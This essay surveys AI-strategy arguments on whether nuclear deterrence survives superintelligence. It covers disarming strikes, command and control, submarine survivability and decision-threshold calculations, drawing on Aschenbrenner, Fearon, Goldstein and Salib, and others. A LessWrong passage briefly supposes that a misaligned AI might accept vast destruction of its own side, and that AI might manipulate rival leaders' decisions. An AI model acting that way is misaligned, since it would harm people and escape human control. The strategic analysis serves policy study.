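# Arguments in AI strategy writing that nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence

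## Nuclear deterrence and the claim that superintelligence could end it

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of dissuading another state from an attack, or some other act, by threatening nuclear retaliation. Between the large nuclear powers it depends on mutual vulnerability, also called mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy much of the other even after absorbing an attack. Since 2024, several writers on AI strategy have argued that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could end mutual vulnerability by letting its owner disarm a nuclear rival. Others answer that mutual vulnerability would probably survive, and some add that AI could strengthen it. The disagreement matters for much of AI policy because the winner of a race to superintelligence could end up ruling its nuclear rivals if they could no longer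 deter it. If they still could, the winner would gain wealth and military reach but could not simply dictate to them.

### How deterrence works

A threat to retaliate deters only if the state could still carry it out after losing much of its force. If a state keeps all its missiles at a few known bases, an enemy that struck first could destroy them and face no retaliation. The state's threat would carry little weight in a crisis, and it would have a strong reason to fire early. If enough missiles would survive, the enemy gains nothing by striking first. Strategists call the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike a second-strike capability. A disarming strike, or "splendid first strike", is an attack meant to remove that capability by destroying or disabling all of a rival's nuclear forces before they can fire. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official,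 described second-strike capability on the 80,000 Hours podcast as the central pillar of deterrence.

The classic way to secure it is the triad of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. All of America's land-based missiles sit in hardened silos, which are fixed underground tubes that satellites can photograph. Concrete protects the silos, and the missiles can also be fired before an incoming warhead lands. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, large trucks that hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels and move in short bursts at night or beneath cloud. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author and fellow guest, said the United States has no mobile launchers for political reasons, because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their roads. Bombers can take off on warning and turn back, but they are vulnerable on the ground. Ukrainian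 drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the remaining fleet at about 60, down from about 67.

Strategists trust submarines more than any other leg of the nuclear triad because seawater blocks radar and the boats run very quietly and can stay submerged for months. The *International Security* article *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* notes that they are widely believed to be secure second-strike forces and examines whether new technologies could expose them. Besides staying hidden, a substantial number of boats must keep operating and be able to receive a launch order, as Stefanick (2025) points out in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*.

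That order travels through nuclear command and control (NC3), the people, networks and procedures through which leaders issue and transmit launch orders. Austin Long of MIT, in a paper printed with the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), divides the work into five functions. Situation monitoring draws on sources ranging from early-warning sensors to political intelligence. Planning is preparing options and targets, decision-making is choosing among them, force management is keeping weapons and crews ready, and force direction is sending the command. In the United States the command is an Emergency Action Message, which reaches the forces by landline or over various radio frequencies. American NC3 has more than 150 component systems, including infrared satellites, radars, and fixed and mobile command centres.

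States differ over who may order a nuclear strike and what happens if that person dies. The American president has sole authority, as far as the public knows. In Russia, an order from President Putin needs a second signature from either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instruction to fire back. The commander opens it on concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built an automatic retaliation system called Perimetr, better known as Dead Hand. Once leaders had switched it on, it would enable a launch without further action from them if certain conditions held. Long's explanation is that the Soviet system had neither a clear line of succession nor enough trust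 between civilians and officers to delegate the decision.

A state can also launch on warning, firing its missiles while the attacker's are still in flight. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China, so the state under attack has to detect the launch, confirm it and decide whether to fire within that time. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes. Its 2024 doctrine's conditions for nuclear use include reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against its territory and an attack on critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response. A non-nuclear attempt to paralyse Russia's forces might therefore provoke the launch it was meant to prevent.

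China seems to be building a similar option, although it still says it will never use nuclear weapons first. The US Defense Department says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on ballistic missiles on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

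### Four arsenals

Their estimates for January 2026 bring out how differently four nuclear states have approached survival.

| | United States | Russia | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 225 |
| Of these, deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 | 120 |
| Intercontinental land-based launchers | 400, all silos | 324, silos and trucks | 475, silos and trucks | none |
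| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 | none |

The United States has about 970 of its roughly 1,670 deployed strategic warheads on submarines, while Russia relies most on land-based missiles, which carry about 892 of its 1,796. China stores most of its warheads apart from their launchers. It has built three large silo fields with 320 launchers, but only an estimated 150 warheads are assigned to them. An attacker who could not tell which silos were armed would have to aim at all of them. Britain relies entirely on four submarines and always keeps at least one at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard. Its patrols lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s and now reportedly last 150 to 200.

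Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power therefore depends on the country. An attacker might need to find only one submarine to disarm Britain, but submarines are the hardest targets to find. Disarming Russia would require hitting silos, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and submarines all at once. Figures for the Russian and American arsenals will also become less certain, because New START, the treaty under which the two countries used to exchange data on them, expired in February 2026.

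### Three routes to defeating a second strike

Lalwani and Winter-Levy name three ways for a state to defeat a rival's retaliation. The most direct is to destroy the weapons. The attacker must locate every silo, truck, bomber and submarine and hit them all at nearly the same time, because any that survive the first strike can be used to retaliate. Silos are easy to find but hard to destroy, and the reverse is true of trucks and submarines. In most unclassified models, the attacker narrows down the area where a launcher must be and then blankets it with nuclear warheads. Better tracking therefore reduces both the time and the number of warheads needed. Winter-Levy concedes that AI could shrink the area by orders of magnitude by sifting satellite images and intercepted signals.

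An attacker could instead leave the weapons intact and disable nuclear command and control, so that no valid launch order arrives. It might kill the people with authority to give the order, blind the warning satellites, or break into the networks. Letters of last resort and Perimetr are meant to make retaliation possible even after such an attack.

The remaining way to defeat deterrence is to intercept the retaliatory missiles after launch. Defences would have to detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads, all in under half an hour. Winter-Levy mentions American talk of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but definitely not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

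An attacker could combine several methods of defeating a nuclear deterrent, so none has to succeed alone. A cyberattack that delays a launch order gives the attacker more time to find truck-mounted missiles, and a strike that destroys most of a force leaves fewer warheads for interceptors to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and that defences stopped 90 per cent of whatever Russia then fired. The strike alone would leave about 90 warheads, and the defences alone would let through about 180. Together they would let through about nine. Whether a government would consider nine warheads hitting its cities a success is a political judgment.

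### The claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that superintelligence would open these routes in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, and that setting them to work on weapons could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates the effect of a technological gap with the Gulf War, in which a coalition some 20 to 30 years ahead beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground campaign. The coalition lost 292 dead; he puts the Iraqi dead at 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the comparison supports an expectation of conventional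 victory but doesn't show whether such a lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

He addresses that question in a short passage that touches on all three routes. Better sensors and analysis "could locate even the quietest current nuclear submarines", as well as mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines to find, sabotage and decapitate the nuclear forces. Robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He also raises the possibility of entirely new kinds of technology, such as a way to deactivate all the warheads remotely.

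Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance". If AI progress were fast enough, he thinks a lead of months might be enough, because superhuman hacking and small drone swarms aimed at leaders and their families could work before any industrial build-up. These are judgments of what seems likely or plausible, and he doesn't estimate in this passage how far a sensor would have to reach, how many drones would have to get through, or how soon the victim would notice.

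Nine months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) put a similar idea more carefully. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. The paper's passage on "superweapons" distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, using, for example, a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices, or next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance, perhaps through a "transparent ocean" that reveals submarines, AI that pinpoints every hardened mobile launcher, or an anti-missile system that eliminates the ability to strike back. The distinction is useful because Aschenbrenner slides from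 the lesser advantage to the greater, but a state could have every weapon on the subnuclear list and still face a rival able to destroy its cities.

The two works disagree about what to do. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win the race. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to use Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to stop anyone from winning it. Under this proposed deterrence regime, states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

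The claim depends on a series of steps, any of which could fail. First, one state gains an AI lead, a gap in AI capability over its rivals. It then turns that lead into working weapons along one or more of the three routes, before its rivals can adopt countermeasures, the steps by which a defender restores the survivability of its forces. Finally, its leaders trust the result enough to strike, or to make a threat that the other side believes. Only then does the state hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

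### Who disputes it, and where

Many of the replies have appeared in policy outlets and on AI forums. In *Lawfare*, a website on law and national security, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib answered Aschenbrenner by name. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), they grant that he could be right but find it "far from obvious". Lalwani and Winter-Levy, who had made their case in *Foreign Affairs* before the podcast, are somewhat firmer. They think the odds are against any state that wants to launch a disarming strike, but accept that very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods.

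The research organisation RAND studies the subject through its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, formerly the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. It worked with Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, to commission the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The collection considers, among other things, whether AGI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities more widely. Edward Geist also works at RAND, and other sceptics draw on his work on deception and the limits of computation.

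*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, restates the argument for MAIM as three claims that lead to two conclusions and examines the grounds for them. Less formal arguments appear on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI forecasters.

Several of the replies concern AGI, roughly human-level general AI, and their arguments may fail for a far more capable system even if they hold for AGI. Nuclear specialists also disagree with one another. The Federation of American Scientists report, which came out of a roundtable with more than 60 participants, warns that AI may erode some countries' capability for assured retaliation and push them to use their weapons before they lose them.

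Writers who argue that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence dispute different steps in the case that it would not. Some hold that no leader could be sure a disarming strike would be complete. Others say that physics and the difficulty of certain computations limit what any intelligence can find or intercept, or that a defender's own AI would hide the defender's weapons and guarantee retaliation. Others argue that rivals may have AI nearly as good as the leader's, and that armed forces may adopt new technology too slowly for a disarming capability to arrive by surprise. Another argument is that a state made rich by AI would have little reason to risk its cities. A separate concern is that a state that expects to lose its deterrent may act rashly, whether or not it is right. None of these arguments settles how much a surviving deterrent would protect a state, since nuclear weapons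 have never shielded their owners from every kind of pressure.

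## What surviving deterrence would and would not protect

The claim that nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence can mean at least four things. A disarming strike might be impossible. It might be possible, but never certain enough for a leader to attempt. A leader might expect it to succeed and still not think it worth attempting. Or a strike might work only against a rival far behind in AI. Sceptics often combine several of these views, but each needs its own evidence, and deterrence would protect far more states under some than under others.

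### Four claims and the evidence each needs

An argument that AI could never defeat nuclear deterrence has to rest on physics or mathematics. Edward Geist makes such an argument, which the political scientist James Fearon reports in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution". A disarming strike requires sensor fusion, which combines data from many instruments into one picture of where the weapons are. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that no AI could do this well enough. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. The argument also has to rule out every way of defeating deterrence, because a proof that nobody can find all the submarines would not show that nobody could block the order to fire. If such an argument succeeded, a well-armed state would keep its deterrent however far behind in AI it fell.

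Fearon makes the weaker claim that AGI, a term he stretches to include superintelligence, is "not likely" to give an attacker high confidence of disarming a state with well-prepared forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that a large technological lead would probably make the strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. Assessing these claims requires evidence about what an attacker could know in advance, such as whether it could test its plan. Even the ability to destroy every weapon wouldn't refute them if the attacker couldn't tell it had that ability.

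Whether a strike would be worth attempting depends on politics and motives. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used that advantage to attack it. Its leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and they didn't want to start another war. The precedent is limited, since America had few bombs for most of that time and its leaders weren't expecting a rival to develop superintelligence. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let a state get its way while giving up almost nothing. A United States with only a decisive advantage might still decide that disempowering China would take too many resources away from its own growth and forfeit too much trade.

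Such restraint depends on who is deciding. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that an AI could accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side if the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild. The author replied that a democratic United States would strike only if it were basically certain of avoiding a catastrophic response, but an authoritarian state or a misaligned AI might accept much more damage.

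The claim that only a distant laggard is vulnerable depends on the two sides' relative costs and build speeds. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) uses a cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. To take hypothetical prices, if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses on cost. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the defence wins. Testing the claim would require knowing the real costs on both sides, including the cost of decoys, and how long each side takes to build.

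According to the LessWrong post, the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a much larger and more varied arsenal but, in the author's view, almost no ability to compete in AI, so its deterrent might protect it only for a while. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome.

A simple decision rule relates the four claims to one another. Suppose a leader compares a strike with leaving things as they are. Complete success would bring a gain *G*, failure would bring a loss *L*, and the leader puts the probability of success at *p*. On average the strike pays only if

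*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If failure would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, a strike is worthwhile only if its probability of success, *p*, exceeds 99 per cent. Geist's argument implies that *p* is zero. Fearon's implies that the leader's estimate of *p* is below the threshold, and Delaney's that the gain from success, *G*, is small or even negative. Pimpale expects *p* to rise with the AI lead. The rule is crude, because a failed strike could leave one warhead or a hundred, but it shows that confidence and motive can't be judged separately. A leader who expects ruin if nothing changes has more to gain by striking, and so will strike at a lower *p*.

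### Goldstein and Salib's dilemma

Goldstein and Salib leave open whether deterrence survives AGI, but argue that it is the most important element of the AGI race either way. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, rivals can still destroy the winner, so the winner won't rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, governments will take dangerous steps to keep their arsenals usable. They might give more people authority to launch, or set up automatic retaliation. A weaker state might even hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, causing a nuclear winter that missile defences couldn't prevent. If those steps failed, the fear of nuclear retaliation would no longer hold back war, which would be a grave danger whoever won the race.

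The part about broken deterrence seems to me stronger for the transition than for what comes after it.

Goldstein and Salib themselves say that a country that became the only nuclear power could demand tribute from the others or annex large parts of the globe. Every government would much rather be that country than face it, so Aschenbrenner could accept the warning and still favor racing. The dilemma also assumes that deterrence holds or fails for everyone at once, but if it depends on the AI gap between particular rivals, it could hold between some and fail between others.

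### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon gives the fullest account of why an intact deterrent would reduce the advantage of an AI lead. He starts from the deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Fearon compares major conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side may win even if it cares less about the prize. He compares conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting limited nuclear damage or a higher risk of nuclear escalation. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as conventional strength.

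Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a minuscule economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. But its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have given it no noticeable ability to stop North Korea's weapons programme. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. Fearon concludes that even enormous AI-driven growth wouldn't let a state conquer a nuclear rival.

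North Korea shows how little an economic advantage can achieve against a state that can retaliate, but it is weaker evidence that nuclear weapons are what protect such a state. The Kim family ruled for decades before the country's first nuclear test in 2006, with China as an ally, and Fearon himself notes that Seoul is dangerously exposed to a conventional missile barrage. The example also doesn't show whether North Korea could still retaliate after an attack with the sensors, drones and interceptors that Aschenbrenner imagines, because no one has attacked it with them.

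Winter-Levy describes the same change as a move from a balance of power to a "balance of nerves", in which the side with more resolve tends to prevail. This limits coercion, because a state can press a nuclear rival on many things but risks escalation if it puts pressure on the rival's territory or the survival of its regime. He says the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on the issues Russia cares about most.

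An AI lead could still affect bargaining in nuclear crises. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear specialists over "damage limitation", the policy of targeting a rival's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they could do. Most academics think it pointless to destroy 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, because the remaining 10 per cent would be devastating. American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. If the American view is right, AI could help the state that leads in it prevail in nuclear standoffs long before it made a disarming strike possible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the related concern that leaders who are safe themselves, and no longer need their civilians to run the economy, may find brinkmanship more attractive.

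### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

A nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes justify the risk of carrying it out. Goldstein and Salib note that America's arsenal didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten America's existence. Nuclear powers generally keep proxy wars conventional, and the side with better conventional forces can expect to win. A state with a monopoly on AGI might therefore start proxy wars with impunity. Wars could become more common without all-out nuclear war becoming much more likely, provided the leading state didn't attack nuclear-armed countries directly. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the AGI race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world.

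Nuclear weapons don't protect even a state's own territory from every kind of attack. In May 2025 India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan during a days-long conflict that Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes as a rare conventional clash between nuclear powers. Fearon also allows that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize land that a nuclear rival values but doesn't regard as vital. He compares this to Azerbaijan's use of drones in conquering Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AGI would favour the defence once several states had it, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

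A patient leading state could avoid any single act that its rival would consider worth a nuclear war, a strategy the LessWrong post calls salami-slicing. It would build up overwhelming conventional forces, demand one concession at a time, and use deniable automated attacks to slow the rival's industry and military research. The post admits that nobody can reliably predict which demand would provoke nuclear retaliation, since one leader may tolerate great harm while another reacts violently to a minor slight. The leading state would therefore need AI that could predict or manipulate the rival's decisions, but the post tentatively suggests that leaders with their own AI advisers would resist such manipulation.

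A country might come to dominate the world economy through growth alone, without hostile acts. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether growth after AGI could keep accelerating, so that the largest economy grew fastest and eventually produced more than 99 per cent of world output. The piece is openly speculative, and its conditions are demanding. A country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output (America now has about a quarter) and stop others from copying its technology. Nuclear deterrence would be a poor defence against this, because a rival can hardly threaten nuclear war over another country's faster growth.

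It is less clear that such wealth would amount to domination. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at 1,000 to one, yet they still can't coerce it on matters it cares about. But a state can keep its nuclear deterrent and still lose its influence abroad, or its government. The Soviet Union collapsed with its arsenal intact, and according to the LessWrong post, the economic pressure of an arms race was part of the cause.

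### An invasion and a crisis over Taiwan

Deterrence protects a nuclear state best against invasion, because its government stands to lose everything and can accept a greater risk of nuclear war than almost any attacker. Fearon thinks that a state able to destroy some of an invader's cities would remain dangerous even to an army with swarms of AGI-enabled drones. This reasoning is sound if a disarming strike is impossible or too uncertain. It is weaker if the attacker could carry one out but had judged the consequences too severe, because once an invasion made the attacker expect nuclear retaliation anyway, a disarming strike might look like the less terrible choice. And if only states with good AI can keep their nuclear forces safe, a state that had fallen behind in AI might have no deterrent left when the invasion came.

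Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so in a crisis there the United States would be running nuclear risks to defend territory that isn't its own. Fearon thinks that if China led in AI, better targeting could help it disable American forces in the Western Pacific early in an attack, although the United States could hide and disperse its missiles there to make them harder to hit. If those forces were lost, the American nuclear arsenal might be intact and still not save Taiwan, because Washington would have to put its own cities at risk to use it. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A nuclear threat over Taiwan would have the same weakness, even though Taiwan matters more to Washington.

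If the United States led instead, it might, as the LessWrong post describes, build a crushing conventional advantage and then try to persuade China's elite that they could not win a war to prevent Taiwan's independence. China would have to give way or threaten nuclear use. Its threat might be more credible than an American one, since Chinese leaders could see the loss of Taiwan as a danger to their own rule. In both cases, the side behind in AI would have to decide whether to make the first nuclear threat, and the outcome would depend on how much each government cared about the island.

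## Uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would be complete

The argument that sceptics use most often concedes a good deal to Aschenbrenner. AI might well help an attacker find and destroy far more of a rival's nuclear weapons than anyone could today, but the attacker's leader could not know beforehand that the strike would get all of them. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Even a few surviving warheads would do more damage than the attacker could accept.
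2. To leave no survivors, thousands of steps would have to work at almost the same moment.
3. No one can test the whole operation against the real target.
4. So no leader could be confident enough of complete success to order the strike.

Much then depends on how much confidence is enough, and few of the writers who make the argument give a figure.

### How much survival is too much

Rodriguez (2026), summarising the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, says that little would change if AI made a first strike 95 per cent effective, because the surviving 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. Winter-Levy's own example there was 90 per cent. Five per cent would be 31 warheads for China and about 90 deployed strategic warheads for Russia.

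"Ninety-five per cent effective" could also mean a 95 per cent chance of destroying every weapon, which would be much better for the attacker. Such a strike would bring no retaliation nineteen times in twenty, whereas one that reliably destroys 95 per cent of the weapons always leaves dozens of warheads. The interview summary uses the figure for the share of weapons destroyed, but a leader deciding whether to attack would also want to know the chance of destroying them all.

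Statesmen have offered rules of thumb for how good that chance must be. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1983 that nuclear weapons make a kill rate very near 100 per cent necessary. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, thought that 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians. Neither figure was measured. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, quotes both men and then looks for an answer in the history of China's arsenal, which for decades was small and easy to hit.

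In the late 1960s China had bombers that were unlikely to reach their targets and missiles that were unlikely to survive until launch. The Soviet Union made nuclear threats against it in 1969, which Wu takes as a sign that the risk of retaliation was still too low to deter. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States had some ability to disarm China. By 1974 American intelligence analysts credited China with a modest but credible ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. Between those dates, China had deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile. It had only about 25 of them, and each ran on liquid fuel, travelled with a convoy of service trucks and took four hours to prepare for launch.

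*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) supports this with models of attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Chinese retaliation was far from assured in any of them. Wu concludes that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence.

This history suggests that a force can deter even when an attack might well destroy it. It doesn't show how much risk Moscow or Washington would have run for something they badly wanted. In 2010 the United States had no motive for attacking China comparable to the fear of losing a race to superintelligence.

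### Ten submarines

Suppose an attacker has to sink ten submarines and has the same chance, *k*, of sinking each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is *k*¹⁰, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *k*¹⁰. If *k* is 95 per cent, the chance of at least one survivor is about 40 per cent. It falls to about 10 per cent if *k* is 99 per cent, and to about 1 per cent if *k* is 99.9 per cent.

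The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of targets. The kill probabilities are illustrative, and 324 is the number of Russia's land-based launchers.

| Kill chance for each target | At least one of 2 survives | At least one of 10 survives | At least one of 324 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 40% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 2% | 10% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 1% | 28% |
| 99.99% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3% |

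On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would probably deprive the attacker of any meaningful victory.

The number of targets that are hard to find depends on when the attack comes. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible. Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, their bombers at airfields and most of their submarines in port, so the attacker would have to search for only a handful of submarines at sea. If there were two, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each would leave only about a 2 per cent chance of missing at least one.

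That is a good answer to the claim that the numbers alone make a disarming strike hopeless. But the attacker would still have to hit hundreds of fixed targets before the defender could fire. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. The attacker would also have to prepare in secret, because it would lose most of its advantage once the defender sent its missile trucks onto the roads and its submarines to sea.

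The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each submarine's survival is independent of the others'. Submarines of one class make similar noises, and an attacker would probably look for all of them with the same sensors and software. A bug in that software, a decoy that the defender had kept secret, or a leak of the plan could save every boat. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw like this saves all ten, and that otherwise the attacker sinks them all. Each submarine still has a 95 per cent chance of being sunk, but the chance that any survives falls from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. Although the average number of survivors is 0.5 in both cases, a strike that goes wrong usually misses only one submarine if failures are independent, and misses all ten if they share a cause.

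Common causes therefore make complete success more likely for any given kill chance, but make failure much worse. They also limit how much extra weapons can help. Firing two independent shots at each submarine, each with a 95 per cent chance of a kill, would cut the overall risk of a survivor from 40 per cent to 2.5 per cent, but the second shot would not help if a flaw made every shot miss.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and Wu reports that there was no evidence they destroyed a single launcher. If each strike had independently had even a 1 per cent chance of hitting a launcher, about 15 would probably have hit. Concealment seems to have made the strikes fail together. AI might have found the launchers that the sensors of 1991 missed, but the coalition's commanders learned how badly the strikes were going only by carrying them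 out.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

In his chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon explains why an attacker would struggle to know its chances of success. Sensors and missiles have to work as designed, and people in thousands of jobs have to perform correctly. Automating those jobs removes human error but adds hardware and software that can fail. The attacker must also catch bombers in the air and destroy hidden stores of warheads that crews could load onto any delivery systems that survive. Fearon notes that the managers of a national air traffic system, which is also very complex, can learn from what goes wrong because the system runs every day, while a disarming strike happens only once.

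If a disarming strike had 1,000 steps that all had to work, and each had a 99.99 per cent chance of working, the strike would succeed only about 90 per cent of the time. A sensible planner would build in redundancy, such as two missiles aimed at each silo and sensors that can cover for one another, so many single failures would not make the strike fail. Fearon allows that an attacker might tolerate some minor equipment failures. His better argument is that, without a real trial, even AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success for so many uncertain steps.

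An attacker could test parts of a disarming strike in advance. A navy can trail a rival's submarines in peacetime and check its predictions against the boats' return to port. Winter-Levy says that the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, helped by noisier Soviet boats and by narrow passages such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Missile crews can fire at test ranges. But nobody can rehearse the whole attack at once against an enemy resisting with decoys and jammers it has never switched on in peacetime.

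Cyberattacks on nuclear command and control are especially hard to test. Winter-Levy points out that an attacker trying its malware on the real network might seem to be starting a war, so it would have to practise on a copy. The copy could be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret and best-protected systems in the world. Keeping access to the real network would improve that knowledge, but the longer the attacker stays inside, the more likely the defender is to find it.

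The attacker may also have to doubt its own equipment. Fearon observes that once both sides are good at breaking into military systems, neither can be sure that its own haven't been compromised. A commander whose weapon fails in an exercise may not be able to tell a fault from sabotage. Fearon thinks that if both sides have penetrated each other's systems to roughly the same degree, this could mildly favor peace, because it makes starting any complex operation riskier.

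### How confident the attacker must be

Let *W* be the value that a leader puts on a completely successful strike, *P* the value of staying at peace, and *D* the damage if the strike fails. If the chance of success is *p*, the strike is worth *pW* − (1 − *p*)*D* on average. It is better than peace only if that figure is greater than *P*. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of success at which a strike makes sense:

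*p*\* = (*P* + *D*) / (*W* + *D*).

This is the earlier decision rule with the value of peace made explicit, where *G* is *W* − *P* and *L* is *P* + *D*. If victory is worth 100, peace is worth 50 and failure is worth −1,000, the threshold is 1,050 divided by 1,100, or about 95.5 per cent. An attacker facing ten submarines would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of destroying each one to reach that threshold, assuming that failures are independent and there are no other risks.

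The threshold rises with the loss from failure, from 75 per cent at a loss of 100 to about 99.5 per cent at a loss of 10,000. Nobody can measure any of these values, so the formula can't predict whether a particular government would strike.

With the illustrative values, a 5 per cent chance of a flaw shared by the whole operation would be enough to rule out the strike, because it would cap the chance of success at 95 per cent however many weapons the attacker assigned to each target.

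Leaders would also have to decide whether to believe the estimate. Suppose their analysts put the chance of success at 99 per cent, which is above the threshold, but the leaders think there is a one in ten chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the true chance of success is 50 per cent. Their overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 99 per cent plus 0.1 × 50 per cent, or about 94 per cent, which is below the threshold. To reach the threshold, they would need to be about 93 per cent sure that the analysis was sound.

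An estimate of 99 per cent can be only slightly too low, but it can be far too high. A government that keeps updating its estimate, and attacks the first time it passes a threshold, will also tend to attack on a figure that is too high, because an optimistic error can help push the estimate past the threshold.

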